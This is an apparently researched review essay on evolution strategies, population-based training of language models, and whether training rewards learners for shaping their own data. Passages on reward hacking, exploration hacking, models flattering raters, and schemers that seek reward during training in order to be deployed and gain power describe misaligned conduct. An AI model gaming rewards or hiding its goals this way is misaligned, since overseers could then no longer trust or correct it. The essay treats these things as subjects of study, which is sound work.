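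Salimans and colleagues compare the noise in the two gradient estimates. For a rollout of $T$ actions, the score function in REINFORCE is a sum of $T$ terms, and its variance grows roughly in proportion to $T$. The corresponding term in an evolution strategy, $\varepsilon/\sigma$, does not depend on the length of the rollout. This favors evolution strategies on long tasks in which no single action has much influence on the reward. But an evolution strategy uses a single total reward to evaluate changes to every parameter at once, and for general non-smooth problems the number of optimization steps required grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Salimans and colleagues reply that the difficulty of the problem matters more than the parameter count. For example, giving a linear model each of its inputs twice doubles its parameters without making the task harder.

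"Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning" reports tests on small networks. On 1,440 processor cores, evolution strategies taught a simulated humanoid to walk in 10 minutes, compared with about 11 hours on one 18-core machine. The machines had to exchange only scores, because each could regenerate the others' perturbations from shared random seeds. On 51 Atari games, the method scored higher than the published results for A3C, a policy gradient method, on 23 and lower on 28, using about three times as much play. Some humanoids learned to walk sideways or backwards, which never happened with TRPO, the policy gradient method used for comparison on that task.

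### Thirty copies of a language model

Later work often used 10,000 copies or more for networks with at most a few million parameters, so the method seemed impractical for language models. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied it to all the parameters of language models ranging in size from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 copies per round. Each copy always chose its most probable token, so the scores differed only because the copies' parameters differed. Qiu and colleagues also standardized the 30 scores, much as GRPO standardizes rewards within a group, but they did so once for a whole batch of questions. This changes the length of the average step but leaves its direction essentially the same.

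On the number puzzle Countdown, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across seven models, compared with 21.4 points for GRPO and 17.9 for PPO with the same number of scored answers. The smallest model went from 0.1% to 14.4% with the evolution strategy, but reached at most 0.5% with reinforcement learning. If anything, the comparison seemed to favor reinforcement learning, because Qiu and colleagues tuned its settings for each model but used the same settings for every evolution strategy run.

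Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, could not reproduce this lead. They used the same implementation of the evolution strategy but a different implementation of GRPO. The table gives Countdown accuracy for the two models that appear in both papers. For Qiu and colleagues, it uses the better of their two GRPO settings.

| Model | Evolution strategy, Qiu | GRPO, Qiu | Evolution strategy, Abdi | GRPO, Abdi |
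|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.3% | 14.8% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.8% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The ranking changed mainly because GRPO did far better in the second set of experiments, which suggests that the original baseline was weak. Across four tasks and two models, GRPO was ahead in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by three or four points. But neither method has a consistent lead in accuracy. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that after 300 rounds the evolution strategy beat GRPO on all four tasks it tested, for example by 78.6% to 74.5% on Countdown.

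### Claims about reward hacking

Qiu and colleagues also claim that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward through behavior the developers did not want. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for answers close in length to the shortest correct one. When trained using GRPO with a weak KL penalty or none, the model sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. It never did so when trained with the evolution strategy, which used no KL penalty. One evolution strategy setting reached an average reward of 0.919 with a KL divergence of 0.81 from the original model, compared with 0.911 and 1.59 for the best GRPO setting that avoided hacking.

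The proposed explanation is that smoothing penalizes a hack that works only at a precise parameter setting, because nearby settings score poorly. This is plausible, but smoothing offers no protection against a hack that works across a wide region of parameters, and the evidence comes from one model on one task.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, used an evolution strategy to make a model's statements about its own knowledge more accurate. Each perturbed copy of the model answered a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, said whether it knew the answer. They warn that a model rewarded only for agreement between the two could learn to answer wrongly and always claim ignorance. Smoothing would not rule out this hack, because a great many damaged versions of a model would satisfy that reward. They therefore gave 2 points for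 a correct answer that the model said it knew, 0 for a wrong answer that it said it knew, and 1 otherwise. A 3-billion-parameter model rose from 0.29 to 1.02 on a measure of how well the statements separate right answers from wrong ones, where 0 is chance.

Park and Meyerson's team chose an evolution strategy because backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients, can't pass them between two separate conversations. REINFORCE can also handle this case by treating both replies as a single output whose log-probability is the sum of theirs. Exploring in parameter space makes it convenient to score a whole pattern of behavior, but action-space methods can do it too.

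### Progress when every copy is worse

Thirty perturbations seem too few to estimate a gradient accurately in a space of billions of dimensions. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method instead works by finding a few good copies and moving toward them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 500 rounds on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, and scored the unperturbed model as well as its copies in every round. At first, many copies beat the unperturbed model. Partway through, the share that did so fell to about zero and stayed there, yet the unperturbed model kept improving.

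This is what happened at $w=4.8$, in many more dimensions. If the score curves downward around the current parameters, perturbing them lowers it on average by $\tfrac12\sigma^2$ times the total curvature over all directions. In so many dimensions, random perturbations differ in length by less than 0.001%, so much of this loss is common to every copy. The remaining differences between the copies' scores carry information about direction. Dailey and colleagues confirmed this by applying the same 300 perturbations at several sizes. Directions that did relatively well at a large size, where every copy was worse than the original, also tended to do relatively well at a small one.

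Smaller perturbations produced some copies that beat the original, but training with them made much less progress. Tiny parameter changes flip individual answers almost at random, and this noise obscured the differences between good and bad directions.

Dailey and colleagues also tried updating the model with only the best of the 30 perturbations in each round, shrunk to the length of an ordinary update. The model improved, but clearly less than with the weighted average. A simple calculation suggests why. If the score were linear and noiseless, the best of 30 random perturbations would reach about 2.0 standard deviations along the gradient. The weighted average, rescaled to the same length, would reach about $\sqrt{30}\approx5.5$, because the irrelevant parts of the perturbations partly cancel. This was still less extreme than true selection, since the learner took only a small step toward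 the best perturbation. A rule that kept the best of the original and its copies would have stopped as soon as every copy was worse.

Averaging still leaves a lot of irrelevant movement in each update. Dailey and colleagues estimate that each update moves a 7-billion-parameter model about 15,000 times as far in useless directions as in the useful one. Training works anyway because the model's performance is insensitive to most of those directions. Once the population is large enough to keep the harm from this movement small, adding copies brings little further gain per round. On Sudoku, this happened at about 30 copies.

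### Low-rank perturbations

Testing many copies at once is slow if each needs its own complete set of random changes. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, introduced a cheaper method called EGGROLL. Most of a network's parameters form large matrices. EGGROLL perturbs an $m\times n$ matrix by

$$E=\frac{1}{\sqrt r}AB^{\top}$$

where $A$ has $r$ columns of $m$ random numbers and $B$ has $r$ columns of $n$. With $m=n=4096$ and $r=1$, this takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. Each perturbation is very restricted, but the update averages many different ones and can change the matrix in as many independent directions as there are copies.

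With large populations, EGGROLL trained billion-parameter models about a hundred times faster than plain evolution strategies, and it was competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks. Sarkar and colleagues also used it to train a small language model from scratch with populations of up to 1,048,576. Each copy was scored on how well it predicted a fixed text, so the copies generated no training data.

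Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that restricting perturbations to $r=1$ adds only 0.098% to the variance of the update at a matrix width of 4,096, when the score is locally close to linear. They also replaced EGGROLL's two tests per direction, one forward and one backward, with a single test. In fourteen settings with models of up to 14 billion parameters, their version did better in eleven comparisons at equal running time and significantly worse in none.

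### Forgetting and random drift

Abdi and colleagues were mainly concerned with the loss of old skills. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown and tested it on HellaSwag, a benchmark of common sense. With the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy leveled off after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. The evolution strategy also moved the parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO did.

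Hoy and colleagues explain the distance as a random walk. In directions that don't affect the score, the updates are pure noise, and after $T$ rounds they add up to a length of about

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{dT}{N}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters. With their learning rate of 0.00075, 4 billion parameters, 30 copies and 100 rounds, the formula gives 86.6. The measured distance was 87.3, while GRPO moved the same model by 1.0. After four tasks in a row the formula gives 173.2, and they measured 173.0. Almost all of the movement is therefore what one would expect if the scores carried no information.

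The effect on other skills was mixed. After the four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 3.7 points with the evolution strategy and rose by 0.8 with GRPO. On an instruction-following test, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects that the earlier forgetting result came from a small training set, one model, one task and one benchmark, so overfitting is hard to distinguish from a broad loss of ability. It adds that neither the distance moved nor the KL divergence has proved to be a general predictor of forgetting.

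Still, the copies in these experiments generated their own answers, and they were all close to the current model. If self-generated data were enough to preserve old skills, the evolution strategy should have preserved them about as well as GRPO did.

### Population-based training

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced population-based training, which keeps the good models in a population and overwrites the bad ones, whereas an evolution strategy keeps none of its copies. Each member of the population has its own parameters and hyperparameters (settings of the training process, such as the learning rate). Each member learns from gradient updates as usual, and the system occasionally compares its score with the others'. In one version, a member in the bottom 20% copies the parameters and hyperparameters of a random member in the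 top 20%, multiplies each hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, and resumes training.

Copying helps in a toy problem where two learners try to maximize $1.2-\theta_0^2-\theta_1^2$, starting from $\theta_0=\theta_1=0.9$. One can follow only the slope in $\theta_0$ and the other only the slope in $\theta_1$, so each gets stuck at $1.2-0.81=0.39$ on its own. If a learner copies the other's parameters and then continues in its own direction, it can bring both parameters to zero and reach 1.2. In Jaderberg and colleagues' version, the weaker learner copied the stronger one every four steps and slightly changed its direction, and most of the improvement came from the copying.

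With 40 agents on each of 15 levels of a 3D environment, population-based training brought the best agent to an average of 106% of human performance. The best of 40 agents trained independently with random hyperparameters averaged 93%. On four Atari games, population-based training raised the average from 147% to 181%. Copying both parameters and hyperparameters worked better than copying only one of them.

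Copying also reduces the influence of early luck. In the two-armed bandit, running several independent learners already makes it unlikely that all of them settle on the worse arm, and with copying, if even one succeeds, the others can copy it. Jaderberg and colleagues also note that an agent's lucky discoveries quickly spread to the rest. But the method is greedy because it copies members based on their current scores, so it can overwrite a slow starter that would have ended up best. Populations of 10 or fewer also gave more erratic and sometimes poorer results.

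Xu, Petrenko and colleagues adapted population-based training to reinforcement learning on reasoning and tool-use tasks in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026). They compared a population of eight learners with eight independent runs on the same hardware for the same time. Because test scores are noisy, a learner restarts from a stronger one only if it is far behind. The table gives accuracy on logic puzzles late in training for learners that started with well-tuned hyperparameters and for learners that started with poorly chosen ones. "Best" is the learner with the highest validation score.

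| Method | Tuned, average | Tuned, best | Poor, average | Poor, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 75.4% | 78.0% | 40.9% | 45.9% |
| Copying, no changes to hyperparameters | 77.7% | 77.8% | 70.1% | 70.5% |
| Full method | 77.6% | 78.1% | 76.4% | 76.7% |

When the runs started from good hyperparameters, the population's best model was hardly better than the best independent run, so a developer who needs only one model could do almost as well by running eight independently and keeping the best. When they started from poor hyperparameters, all the independent runs deteriorated, leaving no good model to keep. Copying alone prevented most of the damage, probably because failing learners could restart from models that had not yet deteriorated. On another benchmark, Xu and colleagues started new runs with the population's final hyperparameters. These runs beat the original independent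 ones but not the population, so the intermediate models copied within the population also mattered.

The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes such arrangements as two nested processes: a fast learner that may pursue a misguided goal, and a slow outer process that selects according to the true one. Jaderberg and colleagues' translation experiment fits this description. Each of 32 models learned by gradient descent from fixed pairs of sentences, while the outer process chose which models to copy using BLEU, a measure of translation quality that gradient training usually can't optimize directly. The test score rose from 22.30 to 22.65. The outer process can also add incentives that the inner one lacks, including an incentive to change the data a learner receives.

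### Self-generated data in a population

Some recent methods mix the two forms of exploration. In *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies*, Hao, Duan and colleagues (2026) train a single student on questions without known answers. Slightly altered copies of a recent version of the student each write one answer, and answers that agree with the majority earn a reward. The student then learns from all the answers through an update much like GRPO's. This raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model over nine benchmarks from 55.1% to 62.4%, compared with 60.2% for a method that samples all the answers from the student itself. A plain evolution strategy lowered accuracy to 52.9%, so the altered copies were useful here for producing varied answers but did not replace the policy gradient.

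| Method | Source of the training data | What varies | What happens to the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model's own answers | Tokens | There is only one model |
| Evolution strategy on Countdown | The copies' own answers | Parameters | Their perturbations are averaged |
| Evolution strategy on text prediction | A fixed text | Parameters | Their perturbations are averaged |
| Population-based reinforcement learning | Each learner's own rollouts | Actions and hyperparameters | Strong models replace weak ones |
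| Population-based translation training | Fixed pairs of sentences | Hyperparameters | Strong models replace weak ones |
| Hao and colleagues' hybrid | The copies' own answers | Parameters and tokens | One student learns from their answers |

Self-generated data appears both in methods that train a single model and in methods that discard whole models. The same is true of fixed data, if ordinary supervised training is included. Whether a model generates its own training data therefore doesn't determine whether training is selection or steering. For example, population-based reinforcement learning is selection among models by almost any definition, even though every model in it learns from its own rollouts.

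The methods differ in how they learn about alternatives to the current parameters. GRPO scores different outputs of one model and uses a gradient to infer which nearby parameter settings would produce the better outputs more often, without testing those settings first. An evolution strategy tests some nearby settings directly, but keeps each for only one round. Population-based training trains the alternatives side by side throughout the run, so it has measured both the model it discards and the one that replaces it.

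## Whether training rewards a learner for shaping its own data

Every on-policy learner changes its own data, but training doesn't necessarily reward it for doing so. In the two-armed bandit, each pull of the worse arm could make another more likely, but no update favored a pull because of the data it would lead to. In contrast, a recommendation system that changes its data by making its users easier to predict becomes more accurate as a result.

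*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides terms for this difference. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behavior. An incentive for such a shift is present if the shift would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to cause the shift more often than by chance, and hidden otherwise. Influence over the data can also limit learning. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that language models can be made to choose what they try in a way that limits what reinforcement learning teaches them.

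### Credit within and across episodes

An episode is a stretch of interaction that training treats as self-contained, such as one game or one answer. Within an episode, reinforcement learning gives actions credit for their later effects. As Demski explains in *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), the policy gradient can do this by crediting each reward to every action that came before it. For example, writing a useful lemma early in a proof can get credit for a reward that comes later.

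In *Partial Agency* (2019), Demski argues that supervised learning gives a learner no credit for shaping its own data, even when one answer can affect later examples. Suppose a slightly wrong answer adds 0.1 to the loss on one example but makes the next example easier, lowering the loss on that one by 0.5. The gradient on the first example moves the network away from the wrong answer. The gradient on the second strengthens whichever parts of the network take advantage of the easier example, whether or not they helped make it easier. Manipulating the data would lower the total loss, but neither update specifically favors it.

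A network could still learn to manipulate its data by accident, if the same parameters both caused the change and exploited it. Demski considers this fragile, because other parts of the network can act as parasites that exploit the easier example without incurring the loss needed to produce it. In a simple version, a predictor averages several hypotheses and weights each by its past accuracy. A manipulative hypothesis starts with 99% of the weight and incurs an extra 0.1 in log loss per round, while a parasite starts with 1% and incurs no extra loss. After 46 rounds they have equal weight. The parasite keeps gaining until the manipulative hypothesis has too little weight to affect the data.

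Reinforcement learning can likewise fail to account for how behavior in one episode affects later episodes. If each update takes the start of an episode as given, it doesn't reinforce behavior in earlier episodes for having led to a good start.

In the comments on the essay, Rohin Shah traced this pattern to the assumption that data points are independent draws from one distribution. A data point is a labeled example in supervised learning and an episode in reinforcement learning. Training that makes this assumption can't give credit for one data point's effect on the next.

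Demski at first accepted this explanation, then decided that independence was not the underlying cause. His counterexample is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that weighs all computable hypotheses and does not assume independent data. It scores each hypothesis by its predictions, regardless of how much that hypothesis influenced what happened, so parasites can still displace manipulators. Shah replied that independence was meant only as a particularly clear case of a more general limitation.

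Demski's follow-up, *IID vs Myopia* (2019), separates two easily confused situations. A strategy that spans several episodes has no advantage if nothing carries over between them. If effects do carry over, a myopic learner ignores them. Under episodic myopia, the learner makes each decision by giving full weight to rewards in that episode and none to rewards in any other. A stricter form, in which the learner chooses each prediction only for that prediction's score, still doesn't rule out self-fulfilling predictions, because they improve that score.

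### Butlin's account of agency

The philosopher Patrick Butlin bases a definition of agency on the difference between these kinds of learning. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he says that an agent must have learned to produce outputs through a process that responds to how outputs affect later inputs. This process must also serve to increase some form of feedback over whole episodes.

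Training does not reward the image classifier AlexNet for shaping its own data. Its label for one training image has no effect on which image comes next. Even if it did, AlexNet could not learn to exploit the effect, because the learning method only compares each label with the correct one. Q-learning does reward a system for shaping its own data when it learns to play video games, because an action gains estimated value when it leads to a situation where high rewards are available, even if another action gives a higher immediate reward.

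Some reinforcement learning systems do not meet Butlin's criterion. Programs that solve bandit problems generally fail it, because pulling an arm does not change the situation the learner faces next. A language model trained only to predict text also fails. In use, each word it writes becomes part of its next input, but its training never rewarded a word for that effect. Butlin also excludes a system that learned to copy an agent's behavior by supervised learning, because the criterion depends on how the system learned, not on what it does now.

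For language models trained on questions with a checker, the result of the criterion depends on what counts as one output. If each token is an output, training responds to a token's effects on later inputs, because the final reward credits the token for the text that follows it. If a complete answer is one output and the next question does not depend on it, the problem is a bandit with many arms.

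### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

Krueger and colleagues designed simple environments, which they call unit tests, to check whether a learning method reveals an incentive that its designers want to keep hidden. In the first, a predictor guesses two random numbers, each with a mean of zero, and its loss is the squared error. The intended solution is to guess zero for both. But if the predictor guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, doing this every round reduces the total expected squared error per round from 2 to about 1.25.

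The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | +½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the learner's reward by ½ in the current round but lowers it by 1 in the next. The researchers wanted a myopic learner, so defecting is the desired behavior. The learner can't observe its previous action, and its policy has one parameter, which sets the probability of defecting. They trained it using REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero, so each action received credit only for its immediate reward.

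If $c$ is the probability of cooperating now and $c'$ was the probability in the previous round, the expected reward is

$$V(c',c)=c'-\tfrac12c-\tfrac12$$

REINFORCE follows the slope in $c$, which is $-\tfrac12$, so it moves toward defection. Carlsmith (2023), in *Two Concepts of an "Episode"*, discusses a similar dilemma and wonders whether an unexpectedly good start might still reinforce the policy that led to it. With REINFORCE, this doesn't happen on average, because earlier cooperation adds 1 to the reward whichever action the learner now takes. Like a baseline, this extra reward doesn't change the expected update, though it does add noise.

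In the experiments, learners without an outer loop almost always behaved as intended in both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which periodically replaces weak learners with copies of strong ones, and ranked learners by their loss or reward in the last round before each replacement. The loss, the rewards and the myopic inner updates stayed the same, but large populations often failed the tests. Predictors in these populations guessed high for the second number, and players cooperated. Failures were more common with larger populations, which contain more unusual learners to copy, and with shorter intervals between replacements, which allow more rounds of selection.

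### Why an outer loop can reward what the gradient ignores

A learner whose policy stays roughly the same from one round to the next has $c'=c$, so its expected reward is

$$V(c,c)=\tfrac12c-\tfrac12$$

This rises with $c$, from an average of −½ for a learner that always defects to 0 for one that always cooperates. The inner gradient favors defection because it compares actions in a situation that has already arisen, while the outer loop favors cooperation because it compares learners in situations that their own earlier actions helped create. In the terms of performative prediction, always defecting is stable and always cooperating is optimal.

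Krueger and colleagues suggest two explanations for this, one of which is that the outer loop covers more time than an inner update. To test it, they replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE learner that maximized the total reward over an interval. This produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round.

Population-based training caused cooperation even when replacements happened after every round, so the longer time span can't explain that result. The paper's second explanation is that a learner's current policy is correlated with its previous action. For example, five learners that always cooperate each earn 0. If one switches to defection, it earns +½ for one round, and another learner copies it. In the next round, the original defector is penalized for its earlier defection and earns −½, less than the remaining cooperators, so the advantage of defecting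 doesn't last.

Such a correlation can mislead a learner without any outer loop. Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning with a discount of zero, which estimates an action's value by its average reward so far. The learner chose a random action 10% of the time and otherwise took the action with the higher estimate. Defecting after cooperation earns +½ and raises the average for defection. Once the learner defects regularly, it mostly earns −½, and that average falls until cooperation has the higher estimate again. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner cooperated most of the time, and in longer runs this behavior persisted for 50,000 steps. A discount of zero therefore did not guarantee myopic behavior, although the result required a particular starting setup, without which the learner always came to defect.

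Demski and a reader had already disagreed, in the comments on *Partial Agency*, about whether evolutionary methods favor such strategies. The reader argued that parameters that help in later rounds should be more likely to survive. Demski answered that evolution is a selection method and applies only indirectly to control problems, such as a robot learning in a world that nobody can reset. The reader later withdrew the argument. Krueger and colleagues' tests fall between selection and control. Each learner's actions have lasting effects on its environment, but the researchers could run many copies in parallel and compare the results. Without parallel copies or resets, there would be no alternative histories to select from.

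Carlsmith concludes from these experiments that the unit developers call an episode, such as a game or a conversation, may be shorter than the period over which training rewards a model for its effects. In Carlsmith's example, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, and the developers keep the agent that does best in the last game. If losing an early game helped an agent win the last one, selection would favor losing it. Researchers who try several training methods and keep the one that works best add another outer loop of selection. Carlsmith expects this kind of selection to be weak compared with gradient descent. That seems reasonable when a developer makes a few choices among finished models, but the unit tests show that frequent copying in a large population can outweigh the inner gradient.

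### Swapping environments between learners

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. A learner that cooperates still gives up some immediate reward, but the next learner in that copy gets the benefit. In the formula, $c'$ now belongs to another learner, so cooperating no longer improves a learner's own rank. If there are more learners than rounds between replacements, no learner returns to the same copy before the next replacement.

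In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of 10 with replacements after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With Q-learning, no run mostly cooperated when swapping was used.

It worked less well in a simulated news service with ten user types and ten article types. Showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. A small network learned to predict their clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each. The population version selected learners by accuracy.

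Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner. It also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster, and changed the interests more overall. Faster learning alone could explain some of this, so the researchers compared learners at equal accuracy. The population-based learners had caused larger shifts at accuracies above 60%, but smaller ones at low accuracy. Some shift occurs in the simulation under any recommender, so the experiment measures only how much an outer loop adds. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable here because the copies develop different user populations, and the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another.

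### When a score depends on earlier policies

In the example with five learners, identical policies can receive different scores. After the first copy, two learners always defect. One earns +½ because the last action in its environment was cooperation, and the other earns −½ because its own last action was defection. Selection by the latest reward therefore depends on both a learner's parameters and the history of its environment.

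Averaging reward over a longer period can give each policy a fixed score again. A policy that stays in place earns $\tfrac12c-\tfrac12$ per round in the long run, whichever policy came before it, because the earlier policy affects only the first round. This works only if the effects of earlier policies fade, which lasting changes in users' tastes do not.

In DeepSeek's reasoning run, by contrast, the questions and the checker did not depend on earlier answers, so a model could not gain by making later questions easier. A curriculum that assigns easier questions after failures would make this possible. The usual policy gradient would not reinforce failing on purpose, but copying the learners with the highest recent training reward might favor it. Selecting learners by accuracy on a fixed set of validation questions would remove this incentive, because every learner would face the same questions.

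## The dispute over calling on-policy training selection

People who try to predict AI systems' motivations disagree about how much the feedback loop matters. A common argument is that because training selects for reward, a well-trained model will pursue reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, rejected this inference in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that a reward strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded action, and that those computations may have nothing to do with reward.

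Turner's example is a robot that learns to put trash in a bin. A person presses a button after each success, and each press triggers an update. While the robot works, its network is processing information about trash and bins, so the updates strengthen those computations. The robot may later discover that the button causes the updates. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to press it again, but nothing in its past training gives it a reason to start.

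This follows from the update formula, since the reward for an output the model never samples has no effect on training. Turner adds that theorems guaranteeing that an agent learns the best policy assume exploration that real training lacks. An agent that had to try everything at least once would soon destroy itself, and people can refuse an addictive drug no matter how rewarding it would be.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. High training scores are poor evidence of this preference, because reward and task completion usually coincide in training. If a robot earns reward only when trash lands in the bin, selecting for reward also selects for binning trash. Turner also notes that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that chiefly pursue it. The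 essay covers policy gradient methods that don't plan, such as REINFORCE and PPO.

### Replies to the exploration argument

One commenter replied that pursuing reward may not require any unusual exploration. Rewards rarely match the intended task exactly. If people rate a model's answers, the model can almost always do slightly better by considering what the raters will like. The ordinary gradient multiplies a behavior's advantage by its probability. A habit of flattering raters that appears in 1% of answers and has an advantage of 0.05 is therefore initially reinforced a million times as strongly as a hack that appears once in a billion answers and has an advantage of 0.5.

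In a related argument, Ajeya Cotra writes in *Appendices without specific countermeasures*, published on the blog Cold Takes, that anyone who expects a powerful model not to play along with training for the sake of reward is claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent consistently falls short of the optimum. Cotra would want researchers to predict such shortfalls correctly many times before relying on one. Missing exploration is a predictable shortfall, as the corridor and the two-armed bandit showed. But it protects only against behaviors that are rare at the start of training, and flattery is not rare then.

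Fewer behaviors are rare after pretraining. In the original version of the essay, Turner asked why an untrained agent would think about reward any more than about the color of the walls. In a note added in 2025, Turner conceded that this overlooked language models, which can think about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training may well reinforce those thoughts. A model trained on text about graders and test scripts can also infer that an action would earn reward before taking it.

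Foresight could also keep an agent away from reward. Turner imagines an agent trained to seek raspberries, each worth a reward of 1. It learns that a maze contains a blueberry worth 100. If it foresees that eating the blueberry would turn it into a blueberry-seeker, it may stay out of the maze, so the large reward never enters its data. A critic objected that such an agent would also foresee the higher reward and go for it. This objection assumes that predicted reward already drives the agent's choices, which is the point in dispute.

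Another commenter traced the disagreement to what selection acts on. If it acts on whole policies, as in population-based training, a policy that seeks raspberries should collect every available reward so that more copies of it survive. If it acts on parts of a policy, as with a policy gradient, collecting the blueberry may strengthen the parts that pursue blueberries at the expense of those that pursue raspberries. Even a policy gradient could leave the agent's goal intact if it reinforced the thought of eating blueberries as a means to getting raspberries.

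Systems that plan, such as AlphaZero, need separate treatment. AlphaZero learned Go and chess by playing against itself, and it chooses moves by searching through possible continuations and evaluating positions with a neural network. A critic of Turner argued that such a system does optimize its reward, because with enough search it reaches finished games, whose results are the reward, and these correct any errors in the network's evaluations. It will give up pieces if that makes winning more likely. Turner accepts that a system optimizes reward if most of its power comes from searching directly for reward, but thinks AlphaZero relies too much on its learned evaluations to qualify. They therefore disagree partly about how much of the system's power comes from search, which depends on how long it can search.

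Another reply is that developers change algorithms, data and hyperparameters until they get high reward at reasonable cost, so a weakness of one algorithm may not last. For example, partial credit made complete solutions to the robot-sorting puzzles common enough to reinforce. But developers remove only the obstacles they notice, and they have little reason to help a model discover a hack they don't want.

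### The behavioral selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model, from December 2025, still describes training as selection, but of parts of a policy. These parts, called cognitive patterns, are computations inside the AI model that influence its actions, perhaps only in certain contexts. A pattern's influence is the difference it makes to those actions, which one could measure as the KL divergence between the AI model's action probabilities with and without the pattern. A pattern gains influence when the behavior it causes leads training to reinforce it.

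Mallen and Shlegeris estimate how strongly training favors a pattern by drawing a causal graph. In their example, a coding agent's actions affect how many tests its program passes and what score a reward model gives it, which add up to the reward. A higher reward gives the pattern that produced the actions more influence over the deployed model, and that influence has further consequences, such as long-term power. They work out which actions a pattern would choose, then follow the arrows to see how much those actions increase the pattern's own influence.

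Suppose a pattern aims to raise the reward recorded in a log file. If it does so by passing more tests, training reinforces it, because passing tests also raises the reward that the update uses. If it edits the log file without changing that reward, it gains nothing. Three broad kinds of motivation can do as well as possible in this graph:

- Fitness-seekers want influence over the deployed model for its own sake, or a close cause of it, such as reward.
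- Schemers want something that follows from such influence, such as long-term power, and seek reward as a means to it.
- Kludges are collections of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, that together produce high-reward behavior on the training tasks.

All of them can behave identically in training. Developers might try to expose a reward-seeker by credibly offering high reward for harmful behavior. A reward-seeker would accept the offer, whereas a schemer would refuse it so that it gets deployed. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should also take other fitness-seekers seriously, although they pose different risks.

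The graph describes only the pressure on a pattern. The outcome also depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, which include the habits a model learns in pretraining and any tendency of training to favor simple or fast computations. They compare the result to a Bayesian posterior, and the comparison is exact for a fixed set of patterns under the natural policy gradient, as it was for outputs.

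These priors affect the self-generated data because they determine what the model tries early on. Mallen and Shlegeris say that many current models probably finish training without learning certain reward hacks that selection would favor, because the models never tried them. Turner could agree with all of this.

They also describe a case where the approach could fail. A model might try a crude hack early in training, receive a few penalties, and never try anything similar again, even though a subtler version would earn more reward than honest work. The strength of each pattern would then depend on a long chain of earlier updates (in Demski's terms, its value would depend on earlier choices), so a graph of one typical episode would predict little.

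Readers raised other objections. One asked what happens if models keep learning after deployment, and Mallen answered that one can ask which patterns have influence at a particular moment. Another disputed the argument that scheming is likely because so many long-term goals lead to it, since the number of goals means little unless one knows how readily a neural network learns each one. A third pointed out that developers also shape motivations directly, by training models on written descriptions of how they should behave. Mallen replied that one can model this as another, more complicated form of selection. But with this flexibility, the theory is compatible with almost any outcome if the priors are left open.

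In a later clarification, Mallen concedes that the original post left out reflection, in which a model reasons about its own motives and revises them, and that reflection might turn out to be the main source of AI motivations. Models that share memories or communicate might also pass on motives much as human cultures do. Neither process has to follow the reward used in training.

### A toy study of reward-seeking

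*Physics of RL*, a blog post that builds on the behavioral selection model, asks when training would favor explicit reasoning about reward over simply learning each task. It sorts rollouts into those that contain such reasoning and those that do not. If $p$ is the share that do, $R$ their average reward and $L$ the average reward of the others, expected reward on a task is

$$J=p\,R+(1-p)\,L$$

Training changes all three quantities. $R$ and $L$ both rise with practice, each in proportion to how often the model produces that kind of rollout. Both can reach the maximum, so a model can master a task with or without thinking about reward.

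On a single task, reward-seeking that starts out rare can take over if it earns more reward than the task-specific skill from the beginning and the skill doesn't catch up too quickly. It can also take over if both earn the same reward at first but reward-seeking improves much faster.

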